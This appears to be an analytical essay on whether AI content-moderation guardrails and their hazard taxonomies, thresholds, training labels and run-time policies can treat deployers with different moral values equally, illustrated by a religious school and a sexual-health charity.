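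Llama Guard's hate category protects people on the basis of their religious affiliation, so it covers contempt for Muslims but not a cartoon of Muhammad. Liberals often make this distinction between believers and beliefs. Many devout people reject it because they think insulting something sacred is wrong in itself, whether or not anyone feels hurt. SingGuard's default policy conflicts further with their views by listing "spreading supernatural fear and superstition" as a risk, which could arguably include a lesson on hell by the school's chaplain.

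### What goes together

The boundaries between categories also matter, because a deployer usually switches a category on or off as a whole. Let *L*(*x*) be the labels that a guardrail gives to content *x*, and let *d*(*x*) be the deployer's decision to allow or block it. The deployer can enforce its policy through those labels only if, for every pair *x* and *y*:

*L*(*x*) = *L*(*y*) ⇒ *d*(*x*) = *d*(*y*)

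In other words, the deployer must never want to treat two things differently when the guardrail labels them the same.

SingGuard puts malicious caricature of political leaders in the same category as personal threats against them. A newspaper that wants to allow savage cartoons of the president but block threats to shoot him can't do both with that category alone.

The MLCommons rule on sexual content has a similar effect on the school. The rule allows clinical descriptions, so instructions for using a condom get the same result as any harmless text. The charity accepts this but the school doesn't, so no setting of that category will enforce the school's policy. MLCommons lets deployers exclude the category where it isn't relevant, which helps a publisher of erotic fiction. But the school needs a stricter version, which the standard doesn't supply, although Ghosh and colleagues expect some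 companies to be stricter than the baseline.

Toolmakers often merge categories for practical reasons. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small guardrail model that groups the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. Its developers started from a public standard because verdicts based on a home-made list couldn't be compared across systems. Both reasons pass the justification test. But merging can only reduce deployers' options, because they can no longer treat the merged hazards differently.

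### What counts as one case

MLCommons judges one answer to one prompt at a time. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that its tests therefore exclude hazards, such as bias, that need a longer context or repeated interactions. A tutoring app might encourage boys who ask about engineering and steer girls towards teaching without writing an objectionable sentence. Detecting this requires comparing many answers. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot project that compares answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender.

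Religious parents might have the same kind of complaint. Over a school year, a chatbot could make faith seem slightly childish in many small ways, none of which would look like an attack on religion. Llama Guard doesn't solve either problem, because it uses the earlier conversation as context but classifies only the last message. Checking messages one at a time works better for people who object to particular statements than for people who object to a pattern, whatever their politics.

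Lists also differ in whom they protect. MLCommons defines defamation as a verifiable falsehood likely to injure a living person's reputation. YuFeng-XGuard extends defamation to groups and organisations, and SingGuard has a category for fabricated or distorted claims about government institutions and policies. So a false story that a ministry hid a chemical leak isn't defamation under the MLCommons definition unless it is likely to injure a living official's reputation. Under SingGuard it is a political rumour even if it names nobody. This protects the ministry, but it could also discourage people from asking about a real leak.

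### Is it all about harm?

Critics suspect that such lists are based on the view that morality is only about preventing harm. The vocabulary gives this suspicion some support, since Ghosh and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm.

The classic statement of a harm-based view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own physical or moral good. He worried about public opinion as well as government. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig, a law professor, describes *On Liberty* as a book against regulation by social norms. So Mill's concern applies to private institutions too, though a company that declines to write something isn't compelling anybody.

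The MLCommons list covers more than Mill's principle allows. Its self-harm category protects people from themselves, though it lets a chatbot encourage smoking or extreme sports because injury isn't the purpose of those activities. Its rule on specialized advice also protects users from their own mistakes. Its drug rule covers unlawful use as well as dealing, and its pornography rule applies even when the only reader is an adult who asked for it.

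The list is also stricter than Mill about opinions. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. MLCommons forbids a chatbot to endorse a violent crime even when there is no mob to incite, although characters in a story may endorse one.

Several of the categories depend on law, and some laws express moral views that have little to do with harm. For example, some countries criminalize sex between men. MLCommons surely didn't mean to forbid chatbots to encourage it, but the definitions don't name a country, so readers have to decide for themselves which country's law applies. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their team, though international, wrote the guidelines in line with American cultural norms and held no public comment period.

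"Harm" needs a definition. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, writing on the limits of criminal law in the 1980s, defined it as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. The charity can say that refusing to explain condoms sets back a teenager's interest in her health. The school can say that a frank answer sets back her interest in a chaste life and her parents' interest in bringing her up in their faith. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt observed in 1999 that both sides were arguing from harm in this way across American politics. Campaigners against pornography and other vices had learned to do it too, so the harm principle could no longer settle who was right. A list of harms therefore reflects a decision about whose interests count and how much.

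### Evidence from moral psychology

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) tested whether people's morality goes beyond harm by telling people in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but apparently harmless acts. In one, a family eats its dog after a car killed it. In another, a woman cuts up an old flag to clean her bathroom. Better-off participants, especially in Philadelphia, tended to treat these acts as matters of taste or custom. Poorer participants, especially in the Brazilian city of Recife, more often called them wrong and thought that someone should step in.

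Haidt and others later developed *moral foundations theory*, which groups moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 2009, Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek found that American liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted all five more equally.

By that scheme, the MLCommons list is mostly about care and fairness, with a little sanctity in its rule on pornography. The two Chinese lists add authority, but mainly that of the state. For example, SingGuard specifically covers insults to a president, while insults to a grandmother fall under its general harassment category. Neither Chinese list would satisfy a deployer who thinks respect starts within the family.

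The theory has serious critics. Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that people who condemn "harmless" wrongs usually perceive a victim, perhaps the dog, the children or the nation. If so, everyone's morality is about harm, and people differ in where they see it. MLCommons would then not be using a peculiar kind of morality, but its writers would still have had to decide which perceptions of harm to trust. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) instead tested the theory's main questionnaire in 27 countries and found that the five-part structure fitted the answers poorly.

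Surveys make it hard to claim that the existing categories are just the things everyone agrees on, but even if the theory is right, they can't show that a guardrail ought to have a category for blasphemy. MLCommons also passes the aim test easily, since nothing suggests that its volunteers wanted to promote frankness about sex. It does worse on the treatment test, because the charity can use the list unchanged and the school can't.

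### A labelling system for anyone's values

A toolmaker's best reply is that a category can describe content without judging it, leaving each deployer to decide what to do about it. *YuFeng-XGuard* makes this distinction, separating "what the text implies" from what a product wants to block.

A worked example in *SingGuard* shows the same separation. A user submits a photograph of a rhinoceros near water under a policy that includes a rule headed "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments". The model marks the rule "observed but not unsafe", because the photograph matches the subject but the policy doesn't define such pictures as unsafe. The heading is vague, so the model still had to infer that the rule wasn't meant to prohibit them.

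The web's engineers tried a more thorough version of this idea in 1995, when American legislators wanted to make it a crime to put indecent material online where children could find it. Technology companies hoped to avoid such a law by offering a voluntary alternative. Martin recounts in *An Alternative to Government Regulation and Censorship* how Microsoft, Netscape and some twenty other organisations joined forces that August under the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The result was PICS, the Platform for Internet Content Selection.

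PICS was a standard format for labeling web pages. Each rating service chose its own dimensions and scales, and a page could carry labels from several services or none. Suppose a service rates a page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence, and a parent has set limits of 2, 2 and 1. The browser blocks the page because its language rating is above the parent's limit. If another parent sets the language limit to 4 and the other limits are the same, the browser shows the page.

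In *PICS*, Resnick and Miller (1996) called the system "values-neutral" because labels could use any dimensions and any criteria for applying them. They compared it to a rule that sets a package label's position and font but not its wording. The Simon Wiesenthal Center could label Nazi propaganda. A teacher could label a set of astronomy photographs and block everything else until the end of the lesson. Companies that wanted to stay neutral could sell filtering software and leave the labelling to others, so organisations with strong values could supply labels without writing software.

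Resnick (1999), in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, later divided filtering into six roles: choosing the vocabulary, assigning labels, distributing them, writing the filter, setting its criteria and installing it. PICS itself covered none of them. Whoever trains a guardrail today usually does at least the first two.

### The objections to PICS

Lawrence Lessig thought PICS might be worse than the indecency law it was meant to replace. Courts can strike down a law, as the Supreme Court did with that one in June 1997. In *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* (1997), he attacked PICS as a form of regulation. He also told ILPN, a newsletter on internet law, that PICS supporters talked about individuals choosing their own filters, although the system worked just as well at higher levels. An employer, an internet provider or a government could set the criteria for everyone below it.

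Resnick accepted part of this. He argued that governments could already block lists of forbidden sites without PICS, and that PICS would shift some filtering from governments to households. But he agreed that it made some government controls easier, such as requiring authors to label their own pages. He also expected more filtering overall, because people do more of something when it becomes easier.

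The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to the labels as well as the filters. Its 1997 paper *Fahrenheit 451.2* gave the example of Kiyoshi Kuromiya, who ran an AIDS information site with explicit diagrams and safer-sex advice in street language. He didn't want to call his own work "crude" or "explicit", but the rating vocabulary had no word for what he thought he was doing. If he refused to rate his site, browsers that blocked unrated pages would block it. Kuromiya was in much the same position as the charity, and his objection applies even if every parent remains free to set the filter.

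In *Rating the Net*, Weinberg (1997) found a clearer case in the service Specs for Kids. It sorted pages about homosexuality into those that referred to it impartially, those that expressed acceptance or approval, and those that promoted it. Parents could choose any setting, but the scheme defined a page that accepted gay people as not impartial.

### What became of it

The variety of rating systems that Resnick and Miller hoped for never appeared. Salon (1997) reported that the Christian Coalition and the ACLU could each have rated the web by their own values, but that only three groups had devised PICS rating systems. The dominant one, RSACi, came from a non-profit backed by Microsoft, IBM and Disney. Microsoft built RSACi's four scales, for language, nudity, sex and violence, into Internet Explorer. So a parent who opened the browser's settings in 1997 saw RSACi's categories, even though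 PICS could support others.

Authors had little reason to label their pages. Martin counted more than 40,000 rated sites in the system's first eighteen months, but the web already had millions of pages. W3C replaced PICS in 2009 with a newer standard that never became popular either, and RSACi's successor closed its labelling scheme in 2010.

As a format, PICS was largely as neutral as promised, since it treated all rating services alike. But other people had to do the hard work of writing and applying the categories, and hardly anyone with unusual values had the means to do it. A similar school in 1997 would have been free to build its own rating system, but the format would have given it no practical help in doing so.

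### Facts that everyone can agree on

RSACi's designers tried to make their categories factual. Website authors' answers to specific questions determined a score from 0 to 4. Showing people killed or injured with a little blood scored 2 for violence, and blood and gore scored 3. But level 4 was "wanton and gratuitous violence", along with torture and rape, and "gratuitous" means the violence has no good reason to be there. Martin concedes that no rating system is purely descriptive.

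The factual questions also caused problems. According to Martin, a photograph of Michelangelo's *David* scores 3 for nudity, because it shows full-frontal nudity and the system made no allowance for art. That label is accurate and suits a parent who objects to all nudity, but it is little use to a parent who wants to block pornography without blocking Renaissance sculpture.

Weinberg argues that this dilemma is unavoidable for any large rating system. People from different cultures apply simple factual rules consistently, but many users don't want the categories those rules produce. Categories such as "artistic" and "educational" are closer to what users want, but people with different values apply them differently. A toolmaker that wants to leave a dispute to its users must also provide categories that match the sides of the dispute, so it first has to notice the dispute.

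### Words that describe and judge at once

Words like "gratuitous" describe and evaluate at the same time. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like this *thick*, and they include cruelty, courage and treachery. *Thin* concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate without describing much.

If the description and the judgement in a thick concept can be separated, a toolmaker can keep the description and discard the judgement. R. M. Hare thought they can be. He took "cruel" to mean roughly that someone willingly causes suffering, together with a disapproval that a speaker could drop. John McDowell doubted this, arguing that someone who saw no point in condemning cruelty couldn't predict which new cases the word would cover. A surgeon, a strict coach and a satirist all knowingly cause pain, and whether any of them is cruel seems to depend on whether the pain was justified.

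If McDowell is right, a guardrail that learns "cruel" from examples also learns somebody's view of when suffering is justified. Toolmakers can test a category without settling whether he is right. They can ask people who have opposing values but agree on all the plainer facts of a case to apply the label. If these people apply it the same way, the category is descriptive enough to use despite that disagreement in values. The table gives a rough forecast of how some categories would do on this test.

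| Kind of category | Examples | What people would disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Contains a home address or card number (MLCommons); gives medical advice without a disclaimer (MLCommons); humans injured or killed (RSACi) | Borderline facts |
| Descriptive once someone names a standard | Unlawful violence (MLCommons); illegal assemblies (SingGuard) | Whose law applies |
| Mixed | Hateful content about people with protected characteristics (Llama Guard) | What is hateful, and which characteristics belong on the list |
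| Thick | Lewd conduct (Llama Guard); malicious caricature and superstition (SingGuard); extreme selfishness (YuFeng-XGuard) | Whether the thing deserves criticism |
| Thin | Unsafe; unacceptable; inappropriate | Nearly everything |

The condom question is one of the easier cases. "Explains how to use contraception" is a descriptive category, and the school and the charity would apply it to almost exactly the same answers, which the school could block and the charity could allow. They would disagree about which answers count as "inappropriate sexual content". For this dispute, at least, a toolmaker could pass the treatment test with a single well-chosen category.

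Blasphemy is harder, because the factual substitutes a toolmaker could offer, such as pictures of a prophet or God's name used as a swear word, would flag a museum catalogue and miss a clever parody. Some people also reject the concept altogether. When a barrister asked Oscar Wilde in 1895 whether a story was blasphemous, he answered that "blasphemous" was not a word of his.

Williams suggested a way round this. An anthropologist can learn to use a community's thick concepts as its members do without sharing their values. A toolmaker could similarly offer a category called "blasphemous by the standards of the Catholic Church" and ask Catholics to supply the examples. A parish could use it to block such material, and a historian of satire to find it. Unlike "unsafe", the name makes clear whose judgement the guardrail is applying. But the toolmaker would need a separate category for each community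 that wanted one, and Catholics would still have to agree on whether works such as *Life of Brian* are blasphemous.

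## Do training labels, scores and thresholds take a side?

Suppose a toolmaker avoids loaded words and offers a category for pornographic stories. The school and the charity both want to block these stories and agree on what counts as one. They may still want different things from the guardrail, because some messages are hard to classify and mistakes have different consequences for each of them.

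### When is the evidence strong enough?

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1940s. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be, and that scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job. If tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is as likely to be safe as a batch of roller-skate bearings is to be sound, a factory might reasonably ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine.

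Carl Hempel later named the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*. A scientist can go wrong by accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Hempel held that values can't make a hypothesis more likely to be true, but that setting a sensible rule for accepting it requires deciding how bad each mistake would be.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas applies this to experiments on whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals. A strict standard of statistical significance produces more false negatives, which could leave the public exposed to a dangerous chemical, while a lax one produces more false positives, which could burden industry with needless regulation. Researchers can reduce both kinds of error at once only by improving the experiment, for example by using more animals.

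### From costs to a threshold

The same reasoning gives a rule for setting a guardrail's threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a violation, *C*_FP the cost of a wrong flag (a false positive) and *C*_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN. The deployer should flag it when flagging is cheaper:

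(1 − *p*) × *C*_FP < *p* × *C*_FN

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of a wrong flag and the harm of a miss. The school rates a wrong flag at 1, because the pupil can ask a teacher, and a pornographic story that reaches a twelve-year-old at 9. It should flag anything that scores above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The charity rates a wrong flag at 4, because someone may go without advice they need, and a miss at 1, so its threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

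| Probability of a violation | Default threshold of 0.5 | Best for the school | Best for the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Allow | Flag | Allow |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Flag | Flag | Allow |
| Above 0.8 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A default threshold of 0.5 is wrong for either the school or the charity at every probability between 0.1 and 0.8. At 0.3, the default lets the message through, which gives the school an expected loss of 2.7, compared with 0.7 if the message were flagged. At 0.7, the default flags the message, which gives the charity an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 0.7 if the message were let through.

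No other shared threshold solves the problem. Moving the threshold within that range only shifts mistakes from one deployer to the other. The midpoint is right only for a deployer who thinks a wrong flag and a miss are equally bad, so it isn't impartial either.

### Leaving the choice to the deployer

The obvious solution is to let each deployer set its own threshold. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave Rudner the philosophical version of this reply. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. A laboratory that tests a vaccine may not know whether it is for children or pet monkeys, and the same probability that it is safe could be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive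 risk?*, maintains that Rudner's defenders still haven't refuted this objection.

A toolmaker can follow Jeffrey's advice by returning a score and letting each deployer set the threshold. The school can set it at 0.1 and the charity at 0.8, and the toolmaker doesn't have to decide which mistake is worse. This treats the school and the charity equally as long as they agree on the definition and the score is a reliable probability.

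Rudner had already objected to relying on probabilities, because a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.7, which could also be wrong. Douglas adds that scientists take inductive risks well before they reach a conclusion, such as when they decide how to classify unclear data. The people who use the results never see those decisions.

Annotators, the people who label a guardrail's training examples, often make such decisions. When one marks a borderline story as safe, the guardrail learns to give similar stories low scores. A deployer who would have marked it unsafe can lower the threshold, but that also catches unrelated messages with similarly low scores.

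Some philosophers reject Douglas's argument. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, contend that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, and that using those values would make its conclusions harder to justify. But they distinguish judging evidence from deciding what to do about it. Blocking a message is an action, so their argument allows values to influence the threshold. It could support the claim that the score is neutral, provided that annotators record a fact about each message rather than their own view of what is acceptable.

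### Whose idea of a violation?

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured how far annotators disagree. They had 104 Americans rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most projects use three to five raters per item. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

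In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the majority's label on 34% of them. The experts considered 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority did not, and the opposite happened in 4%. A guardrail trained on the experts' labels would therefore be much stricter than one trained on the majority's.

Hiring more raters doesn't settle who is right. If 55 of the 104 raters call a conversation safe and the toolmaker keeps only the majority label, the guardrail's training data won't include the other 49 raters' judgments.

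Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, which the researchers acknowledge they can't fully separate from sincere differences of opinion. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. This was sensible, but it could also exclude someone who honestly thought none of the conversations was unsafe.

### Ten years of Perspective

Many organisations have relied on the same set of labels by using Perspective, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It launched in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026).

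Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. But its instructions let annotators apply the label when only one was true. A rude joke between friends could count as toxic even if nobody would leave over it. So could a courteous argument that sex before marriage is sinful, if the annotator expected it to drive people away. Whether it would depends on the audience, since the same argument might drive people away from a forum run by the charity but start a lively discussion at the school.

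Outsiders can't find out whose expectations shaped the labels, because Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were. In an early test, Jigsaw's researchers found that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. They published the result, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. Other researchers found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, but they had no way to trace the cause.

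Perspective's scores also can't go straight into the threshold formula, where *p* must be a real probability. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the messages that score 0.7 are violations. Jigsaw adjusted its scores using a set of comments that was half toxic, unlike real discussions.

Suppose a score of 0.7 does mean a 70% chance in that collection, but only one comment in 50 on the school's site is toxic. A score of 0.7 multiplies the odds of a violation by 7/3, from 1:49 to 7:147, so the real probability is 7/154, or about 5%. To flag everything with a real probability above 10%, the school would need to set its threshold at about 0.84 on Perspective's scale, not 0.1. If toxic comments were equally rare on the charity's site, its threshold of 0.8 would have to rise to 0.995. Neither the school nor the charity could calculate these thresholds without knowing how common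 violations are among its own messages.

Even a well-chosen threshold could stop working, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A website's rule could have become much more lenient without anyone there deciding to relax it.

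Perspective also influenced products whose deployers had never chosen it. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that use it to filter training data for language models and 61 that use it to evaluate such models. If Perspective wrongly removed a community's way of speaking from the training data, a test based on the same scores was unlikely to reveal the loss. Closed competitors may be no better. Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it.

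The service will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool, and says Jigsaw will not directly help customers migrate. Customers will have to choose their thresholds again, since a score of 0.7 on another guardrail's scale may mean something different.

### The same sentence in seven systems

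In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) show how different those scales can be. They combined the names of 125 groups of people with hateful, neutral and positive phrases to generate more than 1.3 million sentences, then ran them through seven systems. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

These averages don't prove that Mistral's service blocks more, because each system can have its own cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes infer a cut-off of 0.629 for Mistral's service and 0.40 for OpenAI's, and they found little documentation of how either company chose its cut-off. Comparing two groups within one system is more revealing, because the sentences about Christians and about "woke people" contain the same insults and are scored on the same scale.

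| System | Average for "Christians" | Average for "woke people" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

All six score the insults higher when they are about Christians. This may be deliberate, since rules on hate speech usually protect religion and often leave out political outlook. But a deployer who wants to protect both groups equally would be better off with Mistral's service than with OpenAI's, and it couldn't learn that from the threshold setting. Fasching and Lelkes point out that applying one threshold to everyone may just move the bias into the score.

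The systems also score praise differently. Positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scored 0.03 on OpenAI's service and above 0.99 on Mistral's. Mistral's service seems to react mainly to the group and OpenAI's to the tone of the sentence, and a deployer could reasonably want either.

The sentences were all in English and built from templates, so they are less varied than real abuse. Developers have since replaced most of the models, so the scores are better evidence that such gaps occur than of where they occur now.

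### Uneven performance

A guardrail can also be accurate on one subject and nearly useless on another. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 150 real policies from eight domains, including education, law and finance. It used AI models to write examples that broke these policies and harmless examples on the same topics, then tested 19 guardrails on both.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines wrong flags and misses into one number from 0 to 100. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on rules based on the EU's AI Act. In education it caught 23% of the violations, while a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 84%. Newer versions aren't always better, since the older Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 on the AI Act rules.

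The guardrails were generally more likely to miss a violation than to flag harmless content. This suits the charity better than the school, and the school can't always correct it. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft's and Amazon's services expose no score to adjust, and that there is no clear evidence that other guardrails' probabilities are calibrated.

The F1 score itself favours a particular view of mistakes. If *TP* is the number of violations the guardrail catches, *FP* the number of wrong flags and *FN* the number of misses, then:

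F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

A wrong flag and a miss count equally. Suppose two guardrails each check a set of messages that contains 100 violations.

| Guardrail | Caught | Missed | Wrong flags | F1 | Cost to the school | Cost to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 40 | 78.3 | 130 | 170 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 10 | 77.8 | 280 | 70 |

A and B would look almost identical on a leaderboard. But if the school and the charity weigh the two mistakes as they did in the threshold example, the school should choose A and the charity should choose B by a wide margin. A toolmaker that trains its guardrail to get the best F1 score is, perhaps without having thought about it, building for a customer who minds both mistakes equally.

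Guardrails can also work much better in some languages than in others. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, compared guardrails on prompts in many languages. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, while Qwen's own largest guardrail scored 92.1 and 88.4 in its strict setting. An Arabic-speaking religious school that chose WildGuard would get far less protection than an English-speaking one with the same beliefs. A guardrail with such a gap fails the treatment test if deployers with some beliefs mostly work in languages it handles badly, even if the gap doesn't come from anyone's view about Islam.

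Translating a policy can change the result. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes Mozilla.ai's tests of guardrails on answers to refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails gave different scores under English and Farsi versions of the same policy. They also often approved answers they couldn't check from the text alone, such as a referral to an organisation that might not exist.

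Some chatbots are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of chatbot models in ten languages. They measured the models' own refusals rather than separate filters. Twenty-two configurations, including all 16 versions of Grok, failed most often in English, while most GPT and Claude configurations were safer in English. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were to handle safely in another language. Native speakers thought culturally specific ideas accounted for some of the extreme cases. A deployer therefore has to test its chatbot in each language it uses.

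### A label for disagreement

Qwen3Guard, the guardrail that Qwen was testing, has a third label meant for deployers who disagree. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it can label content "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or on the deployer's policy. Deployers treat controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Qwen's developers had noticed that the mix of training examples affects how lenient a guardrail is. Doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model reclassify some borderline content as safe. They used this effect to create the new label:

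1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half they trained a strict model and a loose one by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples.
3. They used each pair of models to label the other half.
4. Where the strict and loose models disagreed, they marked the content as controversial.

They compared a mid-sized version with and without the new label on two public test sets: OpenAI's, which has a fairly permissive policy, and NVIDIA's Aegis, which has a stricter one.

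| Version | F1 on OpenAI's set | F1 on Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 70.2 | 86.1 |
| With the label, loose mode | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| With the label, strict mode | 67.9 | 90.9 |

On each set, the single-boundary version did worse than the mode suited to that set. This is the same problem as with the 0.5 default, now shown with real data, and the third label clearly helps.

But "controversial" marks disagreement between two versions of the toolmaker's own model, not between people. If the strict and loose versions both classify a polite explanation of condoms as safe, neither mode will block it for the school. Deployers also can't all be ranked from strict to loose. The school may be strict about sex and relaxed about arguments over religion, while a secular youth club may be the reverse. They could partly address this by combining the label with Qwen3Guard's categories, blocking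 controversial content in one category and allowing it in another.

### Why defaults matter

Deployers can change many of these settings but often have little reason or ability to do so. The forum software company Discourse offers a plugin that sends posts to Perspective. Administrators can adjust its default thresholds, which Discourse describes as "reasonably high". An administrator who keeps the defaults accepts more misses in order to reduce wrong flags, which is roughly what the charity would choose.

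Douglas observes that researchers usually take their significance level from the habits of their field or from their statistics software. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers who used Perspective often adopted a cut-off such as 0.7 without reporting it.

Choosing a better threshold takes work. If one message in 50 is a violation, a deployer has to label about 5,000 of its own messages to find 100 violations to test against. A school with one IT teacher probably won't do this, so it will keep the default. Small deployers that share the toolmaker's view of which mistakes are worse will therefore get a better product for no effort.

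A toolmaker could instead ship no default and ask each deployer how many wrong flags it would accept to prevent one miss. The school would accept up to nine. The charity would accept one wrong flag only in exchange for preventing at least four misses. The toolmaker could convert either answer into a threshold, but it would be right only if the score were calibrated for that deployer's messages.

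## Does letting each deployer write its own policy make the tool neutral?

A run-time policy lets a deployer change what a guardrail detects, while changing a threshold only makes the guardrail stricter or looser. If the school can write a rule against explaining contraception and the charity can write one that allows it, the toolmaker no longer has to choose a definition for either of them. But the toolmaker still has to supply a model that applies both rules about equally well, even if its own staff would never have written one of them.

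### How a run-time policy works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open models (120b and 20b) that anyone can download and use with their own policy.

A policy can be as short as the sample in UC San Diego's documentation, which has one rule, that a request for credentials or secret keys is a violation, followed by the two answers the model may return. The developer's program sends this policy as the system message, where a chatbot's operator normally puts standing instructions, and sends the content to check as the user message. The sample content asks for a secret key, so the model should return a 1 for a violation and the label "secrets".

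The school could write a rule there that prohibits any explanation of how to use contraception, however polite or accurate, but allows content that only tells the student to ask a parent. The charity could write the opposite rule.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports "multi-policy accuracy" on OpenAI's own test of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.6% for the smaller one and 32.5% for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI built the larger one. The test makes low scores likely because OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. If the model had the same independent chance of being right about each policy, it would need to be about 86% accurate on each of five policies, or about 93% accurate on each of ten, to score 46% overall. OpenAI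 doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't work out the accuracy on a single one.

The score also averages over all the policies, so it can't show whether the model serves some deployers better than others.

Limits on time and computing power can bring a fixed taxonomy back in. OpenAI warns that the model takes too much of both to check everything on a large platform, and internally it first uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. If the school did the same with a classifier trained to spot pornography, the classifier would probably let a polite explanation of condoms through, and the model would never check it against the school's policy.

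### Equal treatment as a measurement

Under Patten's neutrality of treatment, an institution accommodates rival conceptions of the good equally. For run-time policies, researchers can turn this into two numbers. Let *e*_S be the share of test messages that the guardrail gets wrong under the school's policy, and *e*_C the share it gets wrong under the charity's, with each organisation's own people supplying the right answers. Then:

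error gap = *e*_S − *e*_C

A positive gap means that the guardrail works worse for the school. Now let *t*_S(*a*) and *t*_C(*a*) be the hours that each organisation needs to write and test a policy that reaches accuracy *a*:

effort gap = *t*_S(*a*) − *t*_C(*a*)

Both numbers matter, since the error gap could be zero only because the school spent a month on its policy while the charity spent an afternoon.

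A model may make more errors under one policy than another because that policy is harder to apply, so a gap in error rates doesn't prove that the model has a moral bias. To separate bias from difficulty, researchers can have careful people apply the same written policies and subtract their error rates from the model's.

| | School's policy | Charity's policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail's errors | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
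| Careful readers' errors | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Guardrail's errors beyond the readers' | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

Half of the gap comes from the difficulty of the school's policy. The other half must have another cause. For example, the model may have learned to treat polite medical answers as harmless.

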